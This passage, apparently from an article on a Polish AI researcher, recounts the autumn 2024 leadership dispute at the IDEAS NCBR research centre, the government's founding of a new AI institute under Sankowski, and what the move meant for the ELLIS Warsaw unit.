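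IDEAS NCBR, where Trzciński developed much of this research, went through a crisis in autumn 2024. Its supervisory board had invited applications for president on July 19. The two candidates were Sankowski, the incumbent, and Grzegorz Borowik, a professor at the state research institute NASK who headed a department applying AI to cybersecurity. According to the centre's notice, the board chose Borowik on September 25, and he was to start on October 1. TVP World's *Poland to form new AI institute after outcry over research center management* dates the change to June, but the centre's notice is more reliable.

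Mass resignations followed. Sankowski called the situation "bizarre" and said all the team leaders were outraged. The *Polityka* award winners objected to his removal in the same letter in which they asked for more research funding. Other researchers and AI enthusiasts wrote to the prime minister to ask for an explanation, and the Sobieski Institute, a Warsaw think tank, supported them in *Zarząd IS popiera petycję* ("The board of the Sobieski Institute supports the petition").

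The science ministry defended the procedure as competitive and transparent. A deputy minister added that the centre had lost 28 million zlotys (about €6.5 million) in 2023 and had earned very little. The critics replied that the centre's purpose was long-term research, not profit.

The critics have the stronger argument about the loss. ELLIS had described IDEAS NCBR as a non-profit organisation when the Warsaw unit opened, and a research centre funded with public money will show a loss if its accounts don't treat that money as income. The lack of revenue is a fairer criticism, because the centre was also supposed to commercialise its results, and Trzciński himself had advertised its links with business. But two or three years is a short time to turn research into sales. Neither the loss nor the lack of revenue explains why the board thought Borowik would do better, and the decision could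 still be poor even if the procedure followed the rules.

The government soon changed course. The digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that he and the science minister, Dariusz Wieczorek, were talking to Sankowski about how to resolve the dispute. The government then announced a new institute, which Sankowski would head and in which the digital affairs, science and defence ministries would take part. Wieczorek wanted it to be fully operational by January 1, 2025. He also promised to reform NCBR, the agency that owned the centre, where he said audits had found no transparent procedures or clear criteria. That criticism seems inconsistent with his ministry's defence of the competition at NCBR's company.

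The new institute seems to have missed Wieczorek's target. In February 2025 ELLIS still named IDEAS NCBR as the host of its Warsaw unit, and ELLIS Unit Freiburg listed the Warsaw unit's move to the IDEAS Research Institute as to be confirmed around April or May. In reply to a parliamentary question, the digital affairs ministry (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji) said it had created the institute with the defence ministry in 2025, and didn't name the science ministry as a founder.

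Trzciński led one of the teams at IDEAS NCBR, so Sankowski's remark about outraged team leaders covers him, but those are Sankowski's words. Trzciński did follow Sankowski to the new institute. The old centre became part of AKCES NCBR on December 12, 2025, little more than a year after the dispute, according to IDEAS NCBR.

The move kept at least part of the original group together, but in an institution with a different emphasis, whose stated aim is to develop and apply AI in security, defence, the economy and public administration. That may give researchers steadier political support, but defence work can also restrict publishing and the hiring of foreigners, which would make it harder for Trzciński to recruit doctoral students from all over the world. The ELLIS unit has some protection against these problems, and against another dispute over a single institution, because the University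 of Warsaw and the Warsaw University of Technology have co-hosted it since December 2025.
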